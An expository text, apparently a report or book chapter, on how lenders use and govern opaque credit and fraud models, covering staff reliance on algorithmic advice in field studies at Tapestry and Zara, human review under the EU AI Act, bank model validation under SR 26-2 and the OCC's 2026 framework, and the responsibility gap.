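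Out of every 10,000 applicants, 400 really have only a short history, and lending to them earns the lender about £16,000. If one in ten of the 1,600 applicants with both signs hid their balances in this way, the lender would expect to lose £16,000 on those 160, which would cancel that profit.

Keeping the reason secret might not prevent this, since many borrowers can guess that card debt counts against them. The lender could instead require low card use for several months, or check for recently opened accounts. It has fewer options with an input like a typing error, which anyone can easily avoid once they know it counts against them. Inputs of this kind accounted for most of the predictive power in the footprint study, so a shop that disclosed its reasons could lose some of its most useful information.

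The case for withholding the reason is much stronger in fraud control. A thief who learns that the bank blocked a payment because of its size will try a smaller one. A genuine customer whose payment the bank has blocked needs to reach someone who can confirm her identity and release the payment, and the bank can arrange that without telling her what triggered the block.

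## How staff treat advice they cannot explain

Some applicants in Europe who are refused by software can ask for a person to review the decision, and many firms have staff check the software's advice before acting on it. Both arrangements assume that staff can tell good advice from bad, even when it comes from a model they can't understand.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Good reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Firms can easily measure how often their staff accept advice, but that rate does not show how often staff were right to accept or reject it.

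Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 90 are right. A reviewer overrides 15, correcting five wrong recommendations but replacing ten right ones with errors. That leaves 85 right decisions, five fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation. The table compares her with other reviewers.

| Reviewer | Acceptance rate | Errors corrected | Right advice spoiled | Right decisions |
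|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| The reviewer in the example | 85% | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| A better-informed reviewer | 85% | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Someone who overrides at random | 85% | 1.5 | 13.5 | 78 |

The reviewer in the example has some skill. A third of her overrides correct an error, compared with a tenth for someone who overrides at random. But she would improve on the software only if more than half of her overrides corrected an error.

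This rule assumes that all errors cost the same. In the loan example, a default costs the lender £900, while refusing a good customer costs it £100 in lost profit. If the reviewer used all 15 overrides to refuse loans that the software would have approved, she would save the lender £4,500 on five defaulters and lose it £1,000 on ten good customers. The lender would be £3,500 better off, even though she would have got fewer decisions right than the software.

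### The fashion-company experiment

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found that staff at a large fashion company accepted advice less readily when they could see how the software arrived at it, in the field study *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. A store runs out if they send too few and is left with unsold stock if they send too many.

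For half of these decisions, the allocators got recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, they got them from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of data and information such as promotions and holidays. Both models gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

The allocators accepted more of the advice from the black-box model than from the simple formula. With the black-box model, stores also ran out of stock less often, sold more items and earned more revenue, although the two models performed similarly. The difference arose because allocators did worse when they overruled the simple formula. These results apply to decisions in which the allocators felt very uncertain, and Brown reports the direction of the effects but not their size.

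To find out why this happened, the researchers held 31 interviews with ten decision-makers, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. They concluded that allocators engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting a readable model's advice because they overestimated how well they understood a complex process.

Suppose the formula gives last week's sales a weight of 50%, the week before 30% and the week before that 20%. A store sold 12 handbags three weeks ago, then 10, then 2. The formula recommends sending about six (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.4). The allocator can see that last week's sales lowered the recommendation. She remembers that it rained that week and sends 12 instead. The rain may explain the drop in sales, but the handbag may also be going out of fashion. If the black-box model had recommended six, she could not have traced the low number to a single week.

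The allocators also knew that coworkers had helped to develop and test the black-box model. People who are unsure often follow others who seem to know more, which psychologists call social proof. DeStefano and colleagues think that the involvement of respected peers reassured the allocators about advice they had no way to question.

### What the experiment leaves open

The two models differed in more than readability, so the experiment can't show that people prefer black boxes. The black-box model used over five times as many weeks of sales data, and colleagues supported it. An allocator could reasonably trust a model more if it accounted for next week's holiday. To isolate the effect of readability, the company would have had to give two groups the same recommendations from the same model and explain the model to only one of them.

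Other evidence suggests the colleagues' involvement could have raised acceptance by itself. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in the journal Management Science, describes an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025) in which people estimated Airbnb prices. They took more of an algorithm's advice when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise, especially if their pay was fixed.

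Higher acceptance helped Tapestry only because the advice was good. The results don't show whether the allocators would have noticed bad advice from the black-box model. If a store had closed for repairs and the model had no data on the closure, an allocator who had stopped questioning its advice might have sent handbags there anyway.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment on post-hoc explanations, which the previous experiment did not test. It took place at a European public employment agency between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors looked at a boosted-tree model's risk assessment of each jobseeker, then kept it or replaced it with their own. One group also saw the six inputs that had contributed most to the assessment, according to SHAP. The paper concludes that explanations can introduce human biases by making people more confident about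 some options than others, however accurate the model is. For instance, a counsellor who sees "age" on the list may start to act on her own beliefs about older workers.

### Price cuts at Zara

Staff can also reject good advice because they are pursuing a different goal. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied software that recommended clearance prices at the fashion retailer Zara. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it more widely but let managers set the final prices. In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the software's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries.

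Zara paid its managers partly according to revenue, so they had a reason to follow the advice. But they were used to their own rule, which was to divide the remaining stock by weekly sales and cut the price if the product wouldn't sell out before the end of the sale. The software was designed to maximise revenue, even if that left some stock unsold. Suppose a country has 100 coats left. At €60 it would sell 70 and take €4,200, while at €40 it would sell all 100 and take €4,000. The software would recommend keeping the price at €60, but a manager following the old rule would cut it.

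Managers' decisions fitted the old rule. The software's median recommended price cut was zero, while the managers' median cut was 19.9%. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week a product needed to sell out made an override about 0.9 percentage points more likely.

The number of decisions also mattered. Each extra price to set within a group of products made the country managers for Zara's own stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely, though the evidence for franchises is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that franchise managers let the software handle the harder problems. The managers for Zara's own stores all worked at headquarters, where they may have felt they had to prove themselves.

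Zara later changed what managers saw on the screen. In 2011, it added a score showing clearance revenue as a share of what the starting stock would have brought in at full price. This had no clear effect. In 2012, it added the manager's own score from the same week a year earlier. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the trend in own-store countries. Both changes showed managers how well they were doing at the goal the algorithm was built to achieve, but neither explained how the algorithm worked.

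Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, so this wasn't a randomised experiment, and the franchises might have caught up anyway. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Chance could explain part of that pattern, since managers with unusually low or high adherence in one season tend to move back towards the average. The adherence figures also include cases where a manager would have picked the same price without the advice.

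Explanations may therefore help or hurt depending on what they cover. The fashion allocators saw how the formula made its recommendations and looked for faults in it, while Zara's managers learned whether their own decisions were working.

### Facts the model doesn't have

In a field experiment, an American car parts chain let staff adjust the demand forecasts that went into its stock software, rather than the software's output (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025; also summarised in the Management Science introduction). The adjustments raised profits by 4.92% on average and helped most with high-margin products, products from large suppliers and products with a short sales history.

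When a part is new, a model has little history to learn from, but an employee may know that local garages have started to fit it. If she raises the forecast, the software can still work out how many parts to order given the cost of storing them. If she overrides the order instead, she has to both forecast demand and work out the order quantity herself.

Having some control can also make people more willing to use software. The same introduction cites Kawaguchi (2021), who studied a retail business that fed workers' own forecasts into its algorithm.

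Frequent overrides may mean that the software is flawed. According to Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, several research teams improved an algorithm after learning why users overrode it. One team, Sun and colleagues, studied warehouse packing. If software chooses boxes by volume alone, for example, a packer may take a larger one because she knows the contents don't bend. In that case, training her to follow the advice would only slow her down.

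Loan evaluators have also improved on an algorithm. Wang and colleagues (2025), again in the Management Science introduction, tested four arrangements, varying how rich the information was and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons. In all four, evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. An evaluator who always agrees with the algorithm adds nothing, so the gain had to come from disagreements. The gain was much larger when evaluators looked for inconsistencies in the algorithm's advice and used them to decide when to override it.

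Evaluators may have succeeded where allocators failed because the two jobs offer different information. A loan file can contain facts about one person that the model doesn't use, such as a letter from an employer. An allocator predicting next week's handbag sales mostly relies on the same sales figures as the model and can add little except an interpretation of them.

Access to more information doesn't guarantee better overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who use an algorithm to help decide bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than random overrides would have. The researchers had to develop new methods to measure this, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Lenders likewise can't observe whether the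 applicants they refused would have repaid.

People may have useful information and still give it the wrong weight. In three experiments reported in Management Science, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to average their own forecast with the software's using the same weights, whether or not they know something the software doesn't.

Suppose the software forecasts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The manager expects 200 and always splits the difference, so she orders 150. If she expects 200 because of an outdoor concert that isn't in the software's data, 150 is too few. If she has only a hunch, 150 is probably too many. In the experiments, people made better use of the advice when they knew which inputs the algorithm considered. The manager would need only a list of the inputs, not an understanding of the whole model, to see that concerts were missing.

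Staff can't learn from these mistakes if they never see the results they need. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines why supermarket staff who have run out of a product then order less of it than the system proposes, when one would expect them to order more. It attributes this to "censorship bias". If a shop stocks 20 loaves and sells out by noon, it records sales of 20, even if customers wanted 35. A manager who takes 20 as the demand will think a proposal of 35 is too high, reduce it and run out again.

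### After a mistake, and in a hurry

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on software even when it does better than the alternative. People can develop it after seeing the software make a mistake. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust* describes experiments in which some people came to distrust an AI system after a single failure. One failure is usually weak evidence that a system is unreliable. If a system has been right in 90 of 100 cases and gets the next one wrong, its success rate falls only from 90% to 89.1%.

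In the same experiments, people trusted the system too much. The researchers measured this by the "weight of advice", which is how far someone moves from their first estimate, divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it scores 1. In the article's example, a user first puts the chance of an event at 25%, then moves to 75% after the AI puts it at 50%. The weight is 2 because the user moved 50 percentage points when the advice was 25 points away.

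People also compare advice with their own experience and with what others do. Liu and colleagues (2023), covered in the Management Science introduction, studied a ride-hailing platform that recommended places for drivers to go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it didn't fit their experience of that location at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something different. At Tapestry, by contrast, peers had made following the algorithm more acceptable.

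Overconfidence is another cause of aversion to algorithms. In an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), 34% of managers handed hiring decisions to an algorithm, but 50% did so after getting feedback on their own hiring performance. Explaining the algorithm had little effect. This fits the Zara result, where managers also changed their behaviour after seeing their own performance in a form they could judge.

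The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept software's advice without enough scrutiny. A heavy workload can encourage it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite Snyder and colleagues (2022), who found that workers relied more on algorithmic recommendations when they had more to do. Zara's franchise managers did much the same. An officer with 150 working hours a month can spend 18 minutes on each of 500 recommendations but less than two minutes on each of 5,000, which is too little time to discover that an applicant spent twenty years borrowing abroad.

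Staff who have only two minutes to review a recommendation may be right to defer to the software, because an override made that quickly is unlikely to improve on a good model. The firm is at fault if it counts such a brief review as a check on the software.

In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants also gave the software too much weight when they had valuable information of their own. Someone who always averages their own judgement with the software's in the same way will trust it too much in some cases and too little in others, so a campaign to make staff trust the software more, or less, would fix one problem but worsen the other.

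### Human review as a legal safeguard

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output.

An experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen casts doubt on whether people can do this. Participants made predictions with the help of a risk assessment tool. In every condition the researchers tried, participants couldn't judge the tool's accuracy or their own. They didn't rely on the tool more when it performed better, and they showed bias in how they responded to it. The participants were online workers rather than trained officers, so the results may not carry over fully to banks. However, the bail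 judges were trained and experienced, and they mostly did badly too.

Green has since argued that people can't do what oversight rules require, and that such rules can therefore make flawed software look safe. The evidence from loan evaluators and car parts shows that people can do so in some tasks. But it supports a narrower claim, that a firm shouldn't assume its reviewers improve accuracy until it has measured whether they do.

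Review can become harmful as software improves. *In-Mind*'s "Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse" reports that people working with AI often do worse than the AI would alone, and attributes this to how people deal with highly reliable systems. Simple arithmetic explains part of it. Suppose a reviewer notices 80% of wrong recommendations and mistakenly overrides 5% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations from each of two systems.

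| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 980 |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 16 |
| Right advice spoiled | 45 | 49 |
| Right after review | 935 | 947 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but she improves the older system's results and worsens the newer one's, because the newer one leaves her few errors to correct and many right answers to change wrongly. Her review neither helps nor hurts overall when a system is right about 94% of the time. A bank that buys a better model and keeps its review procedure could lose much of the improvement without noticing.

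Firms can avoid this by requiring reviewers to name a fact the model didn't have, or an error in its data, before they override it. The missing loans from abroad would qualify, but a feeling that 20% sounds too high would not. The rule wouldn't reveal that a model handles complete and correct data badly, so firms have to test for that fault on many cases.

Firms can also design the advice around the people who receive it. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports an online hiring experiment in which people with an algorithm outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone only when its recommendations were designed to complement human choices. Participants were fairly good at deciding when to comply. For example, they correctly overrode the algorithm for engineering candidates, though somewhat erratically. Of the 961 people who received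 recommendations, 376 got a question about their own algorithm wrong, so an employer can't assume that staff understand even a short description.

A retailer can measure whether overrides help by putting a random half of them into effect and following the software in the rest. If the shops where overrides took effect don't sell more than the others, the overrides aren't helping. A lender has less freedom to do this, because an applicant with a legal right to a review wouldn't get a real one if the lender could discard the result at random.

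Customers may value human involvement even when it doesn't improve the advice. In a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) on financial advice, reported in the Management Science introduction, involving a human adviser didn't change the quality of the AI's advice, but clients trusted it more and followed it more often, particularly when it recommended riskier investments. Clients benefited from following it, but with worse software, the adviser's presence would have made them more likely to follow bad advice.

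The case for review is strongest when applicants ask for it, because people with a mistake in their file have more reason to complain. Suppose 30% of the recommendations that applicants contest are wrong. For every 1,000 contested recommendations, the reviewer from the table would correct 240 wrong ones and wrongly overturn 35 correct ones, raising the number of correct decisions from 700 to 905. She would also have more time for each application, and the applicant could tell her about facts missing from the file.

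A lender in the EU can't simply replace routine checks with review on request, since its decisions might then be solely automated and fall under the GDPR's restrictions. Review on request would also miss applicants who have good grounds to complain but don't know it, including anyone whose refusal letter didn't mention the part of the file that was wrong.

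## How banks test models they cannot explain

An officer who reviews one recommendation at a time can't see a fault that only appears across thousands of cases. Banks look for such faults through model validation, which means having a model's design and results tested by people who can judge them objectively. The main US guidance on validation is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, from 2011. It divides validation into checking that the design is sound, comparing the model's outputs with what actually happened, and monitoring the model in use.

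The regulators also describe "effective challenge" as part of sound practice. This is critical review by experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A statistician whose bonus depends on how many loans the bank approves lacks independence. An outside professor may have no standing if the lending department can ignore her report. Standing matters especially with a black-box model, because a validator who can't point to a faulty rule can only cite odd results against the developers' accuracy figures.

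### Checking the design

A validator can check whether each line of a scorecard makes sense. She can't do this with a model made of 600 decision trees, so she has to test how the model behaves. In a sensitivity test, she changes an input and records how the prediction changes. If the predicted risk falls when an applicant has more missed payments, she asks the developers why.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. In the loan example, a short history adds 2 points to an applicant's risk if card use is low but 12 points if it is high. A validator who started only from applicants with low card use would conclude that history hardly matters. She needs to start from varied applicants and change inputs in pairs. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, testing every pair in all four settings takes up to 179,400 predictions for each starting applicant, which is easy for a bank that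 runs the model on its own computers.

The validator can also build a simpler benchmark model from one-question trees and look at where it disagrees with the black box. For people whose only warning sign is a short history, the benchmark predicts a default rate of 12.4% and the black box predicts 6%. Suppose the bank left 400 loans to such people out of the training data for both models, and 24 of them defaulted. The benchmark would have predicted about 50 defaults, and if it were right, chance would almost never produce as few as 24. The validator would then have good evidence for the black box's prediction, even though she hasn't traced how its trees reach it.

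If the two models agree, she learns less. They may share a fault in the data, such as incomes that a dishonest broker inflated.

SR 26-2 says that checking a model's theory may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. It doesn't say which of the two to prefer. Benchmarking looks like a stronger test than Shapley values, because two models that treat applicants very differently can have identical Shapley values, while benchmarking compares actual predictions and outcomes.

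A bank can also limit how it uses a model whose design it can't fully check. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors, under which insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. A bank could similarly use a scorecard for its recommendations, and send an application to an officer when the black box's result differs greatly from the scorecard's.

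### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A bank can test a model it cannot explain by comparing the model's predictions with actual repayments, first on loans left out of its training data and then on loans the bank makes using its recommendations.

The total number of defaults isn't enough. The table gives invented results for 4,000 loans.

| Average predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
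|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 70 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 8.5% | 1,000 | 85 | 55 |
| All loans | 4,000 | 175 | 175 |

The total is exactly right, but the model exaggerates the differences between borrowers. The gaps in the first and third rows are too large to be due to chance. If the bank sets interest rates from these predictions, it charges the first group too little and the third too much. The bank can correct the error without knowing why the model exaggerates, by using each group's observed default rate instead of the predicted one.

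This method suits models that predict a number. It is harder to apply to a language model that writes credit memos, because there is no single correct memo to compare its output with. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has observed that banks may struggle to find a ready source of correct answers for some newer uses of generative AI (cited in Pérez-Cruz et al.).

### Monitoring the model in use

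Because defaults are slow to appear, lenders also watch for changes in who is applying. Many use the population stability index. If e is a group's share of applicants when the bank built the model and a is its share now, the index is:

sum over groups of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If the shares of the four kinds of applicant in the loan example changed from 16%, 64%, 4% and 16% to 12%, 40%, 8% and 40%, the index would be about 0.37. A common rule of thumb is to investigate anything above 0.25.

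The index measures only who is applying, so it would not detect the added risk if a recession made the same kinds of applicants riskier. Missed first payments would show that risk earlier than defaults would.

Language models need a stability test as well, because their answers to the same input vary. Suppose a model recommends refusing a borderline applicant in 10% of runs and approving him in the rest. If the bank runs his application five times, there is a 59% chance that all five answers agree and the bank misses the inconsistency. With twenty runs, the chance falls to 12%.

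Rare failures are harder to catch. If an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of catching one. The bank would need to test about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance, so it also needs a way to stop or reverse such actions when they happen.

### Models from outside suppliers

A bank can run many of these tests on a model it has bought, using invented applications and its own repayment records, but cost may limit how many. If the supplier charges 10p per score, testing every pair of inputs for a single starting applicant could cost nearly £18,000, so the validator would have to choose the pairs most likely to matter.

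She can also check whether the supplier has changed the model without telling the bank. If she submits the same 1,000 invented applications every week, a different score for any of them suggests a change. With a language model, she would have to compare the share of applications refused over many runs.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, US regulators accepted in their 2011 guidance that banks may have to rely more on sensitivity tests and benchmarks when they lack full information about a supplier's model. In SR 26-2, the regulators acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology. They still call it sound practice to understand a bought model's design and the data behind it, but don't explain how a bank could do this if the supplier refuses to help.

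Other countries are more explicit about suppliers' models. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that firms must not consider such a model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Applied literally, the Emirati rule would exclude most commercial language models, since customers don't know how the developers trained them.

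### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The regulators say in SR 26-2 that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model therefore has to show more than a departure from the guidance.

The regulators expect the new text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They argue that a practice can work well at one bank and badly at another that has different risks or uses the model for another purpose. They also give banks more freedom in how they organise validation, because they judge it by its rigour and not by where the validators sit in the bank's structure. A small bank therefore doesn't have to set up a separate department, but the validators' independence becomes more important.

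SR 26-2 covers boosted trees and other conventional machine learning. It excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although the regulators say a bank's own risk management should still decide how to control them. The guidance covers a lender's fraud model, for example, but not the language model that writes its credit memos. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns themselves.

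*Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew some more specific advice, including the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the 2021 model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, for models whose design was hard to evaluate, the booklet called for a judgement on whether the level of explainability suited the model's use. In SR 26-2, interpretability is only one possible way to assess a design. The OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

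### The framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework on 4 November to help the agency's examiners assess the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. President Trump made "super intelligence" the US government's official term for what it used to call artificial intelligence in an executive order he signed on 29 September, as PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) explains. In the framework, the OCC (2026) defines super intelligence as the technologies that US law already called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so a system can qualify without being better than people at anything. The agency says it prepared the framework with the help of super intelligence and that a human reviewed and approved it.

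Examiners are expected to focus more on what could go wrong than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

The OCC's framework sorts AI uses into four tiers. The top tier is for systems that act partly or fully on their own and could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The bottom tier is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting, where people take part in the loan decision, in the second. The tiers are illustrative, and the framework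 doesn't require a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

The difference between the first two tiers depends heavily on the reviewer. If an officer approves whatever an underwriting assistant recommends, the assistant works much like an automated system. The OCC therefore asks whether reviewers have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate a recommendation and to reject, change or stop it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* notes that clicking a button to approve each output will not necessarily count as meaningful oversight. An officer with less than two minutes for each application would probably lack the capacity to evaluate it.

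Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) suggests that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that oversight was effective. These records do not, however, show whether reviewers' overrides improved the decisions.

The OCC also recognises that validating a model once may not be enough when its answers vary or its supplier keeps changing it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. When a bank buys a system, examiners can consider whether the supplier must warn the bank of important changes and whether the bank can see what the supplier's agents are doing.

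Like SR 26-2, the framework is not binding. Banks aren't expected to use it to assess themselves, and departing from it isn't enough by itself to justify a formal finding against a bank.

### Better Markets' criticism

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can call its processes credible. The week before, the group had called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI.

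The framework still takes explanations into account, since one factor in choosing a tier is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires banks to give applicants specific reasons, and the OCC can't waive that requirement. The group has a stronger case for audits, because an accurate reason in one applicant's letter doesn't show whether the model treats similar applicants differently.

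Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, said that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, boards and senior managers "may" identify accountable executives and receive information about important uses, which is weaker than a statement of responsibility. Basil also called the guidance inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one and says that banks needn't set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept, but Morrison Foerster's summary says that the board may set one. These positions are consistent if the limit is optional, though a bank might reasonably want clearer advice.

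The OCC argues that AI mostly changes risks that banks already manage. A wrongly refused loan is a credit and compliance problem whether a person or a program made the mistake, and a separate AI department might miss how it affects the rest of the bank. The agency also argues that well-controlled AI can detect more fraud, lower costs and widen access to financial services. It expects to revise the framework regularly because the technology is changing quickly. These are good reasons for flexible methods, but not for letting a bank skip testing altogether.

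### The UK, Canada and Singapore

British rules are more specific about explainability. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles of May 2023, a model that is hard to explain counts as more complex, and riskier models need more frequent and intensive checks. Banks must also understand a model's strengths and limitations and tell its users about them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that such rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

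Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, said in a November 2023 draft guideline that it expected validators to make sure that the people who need to understand a model can do so. The regulator adopted the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027.

Singapore's principles for AI in finance focus more on customers. They call for firms to give people a way to ask about decisions made with AI, appeal against them and request a review. A refused applicant could use this to point out loans missing from his file, which validating the model would not reveal to the bank. But appeals wouldn't help the bank discover that its model exaggerates the differences between borrowers, so it still needs validation.

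### A proposal to accept less explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), propose letting banks use some models that fall short of explainability standards. A model would qualify if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models, its explanations fell only slightly short, and its use wasn't too risky. The paper gives their views, not the official position of the BIS.

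In return, the bank would need safeguards, such as human oversight and frequent stability tests, some run by outsiders. It might also need circuit breakers, which stop a model automatically when something extreme happens. Suppose a lender handles 1,000 applications a day and its model normally refuses 16%. Chance moves the daily figure by only about one percentage point, so the lender could stop the model if refusals fell below 11% or rose above 21%. If a faulty data feed gave every applicant a short history, refusals would jump to 80% and the circuit breaker would stop the model the same day. Like the stability index, this circuit breaker would not detect a change in how borrowers repay.

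The exception would be hard to define, since there is no accepted measure of how well a model can be explained. Regulators would have to decide what counts as a small shortfall for each use.

### Showing in advance that a model is better

The proposal also assumes that a bank can prove a model performs better before relying on it. That result depends partly on the benchmark, so a bank could meet the standard by choosing a weak one. In the tests on credit data described earlier, boosted trees clearly beat logistic regression, but on the largest datasets they hardly beat an additive model that people can read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite work by the Canadian regulator and the Global Risk Institute suggesting that complex models don't always predict better.

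Even with a fair benchmark, a lender can observe only part of the difference between a new model and the old one. Suppose it runs both on 10,000 applications without acting on the new model's advice, and they disagree about 1,000 applicants.

| Old model | New model | Applicants | Default rate predicted by new model | Gain if it is right | Does the lender see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
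| Lend | Refuse | 400 | 20% | £40,000 | Yes |
| Refuse | Lend | 600 | 6% | £24,000 | No |

The gains assume, as before, that the lender earns £100 on a repaid loan and loses £900 on a default. The lender can confirm the first row by waiting for repayments. If 15% of the people in the second row defaulted, lending to them would lose £30,000, and the new model's total advantage would fall from £64,000 to £10,000.

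The lender could find out by lending to 200 of the 600, chosen at random. If 12 defaulted, the true default rate would probably be between about 3% and 9%, below the 10% at which such loans start to lose money. This is good evidence, but the lender can get it only by acting on the model's advice and waiting to see who defaults. It would therefore make more sense to allow a limited number of loans temporarily than to grant a full exception in advance.

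The premise is more realistic for card fraud, because customers usually report fraudulent payments within weeks. A bank can test a new model on a small random share of payments and soon have thousands of results.

Testing against past results is least realistic for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. These models have to be right about rare bad years, and a bank's records may contain only one or two. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models for only some types of exposure, or applying a stricter output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. If the standard formula requires £100 million, a complex model calculates £60 million and the floor is 80% of the standard requirement, the bank must hold £80 million. The extra £20 million would absorb some of the loss if the model was wrong, but the bank could not lower its requirement further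 by improving the model.

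## Who answers when the advice does harm

Extra capital protects a bank against losses from its own bad models, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused on a model's recommendation. That applicant may want an explanation, an apology or money. People call all of these "accountability", but a firm can owe one without owing the others. A firm is answerable if it has to give an account of a decision, blameworthy if it acted wrongly or carelessly, and liable if it has to pay or put things right.

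Suppose a thief spends £400 with a stolen card. The bank's fraud model rates the payment as normal, and a careful analyst with the same data would have agreed. In the UK, the bank must generally refund the customer anyway, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Holding the bank liable without fault is reasonable because it chose the model and can spread the cost over all its customers. Conversely, managers who never test a model are careless, but they owe no compensation if it happens to cause no harm.

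### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which means they can predict its behaviour and change it.
2. A learning machine gets its behaviour from data and experience, not from rules its makers wrote.
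3. Neither its makers nor its users can predict everything it will do, so they don't fully control it.
4. When it does harm they couldn't predict, nobody is responsible.

Matthias didn't think society would give up such machines, so he expected it to have to deal with the gap.

The argument fits lending software less well than it fits a robot that keeps learning. Lenders usually stop training a model before they use it, so they can test it as much as they like. They know roughly how many refusals will be mistakes, though not which ones. In the loan example, 1,280 of the 1,600 applicants with both warning signs would have repaid. The lender refuses them all because it would lose more on the other 320 than it would earn on the 1,280, so it can hardly claim that those 1,280 mistakes were unforeseeable.

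Critics mostly attack the first premise. A drunk driver may have little control of the car when it crashes, but people blame him because he chose to drink and drive. They argue that a firm that chooses to use a system nobody understands is likewise to blame for the harm, because it knew it couldn't predict the results.

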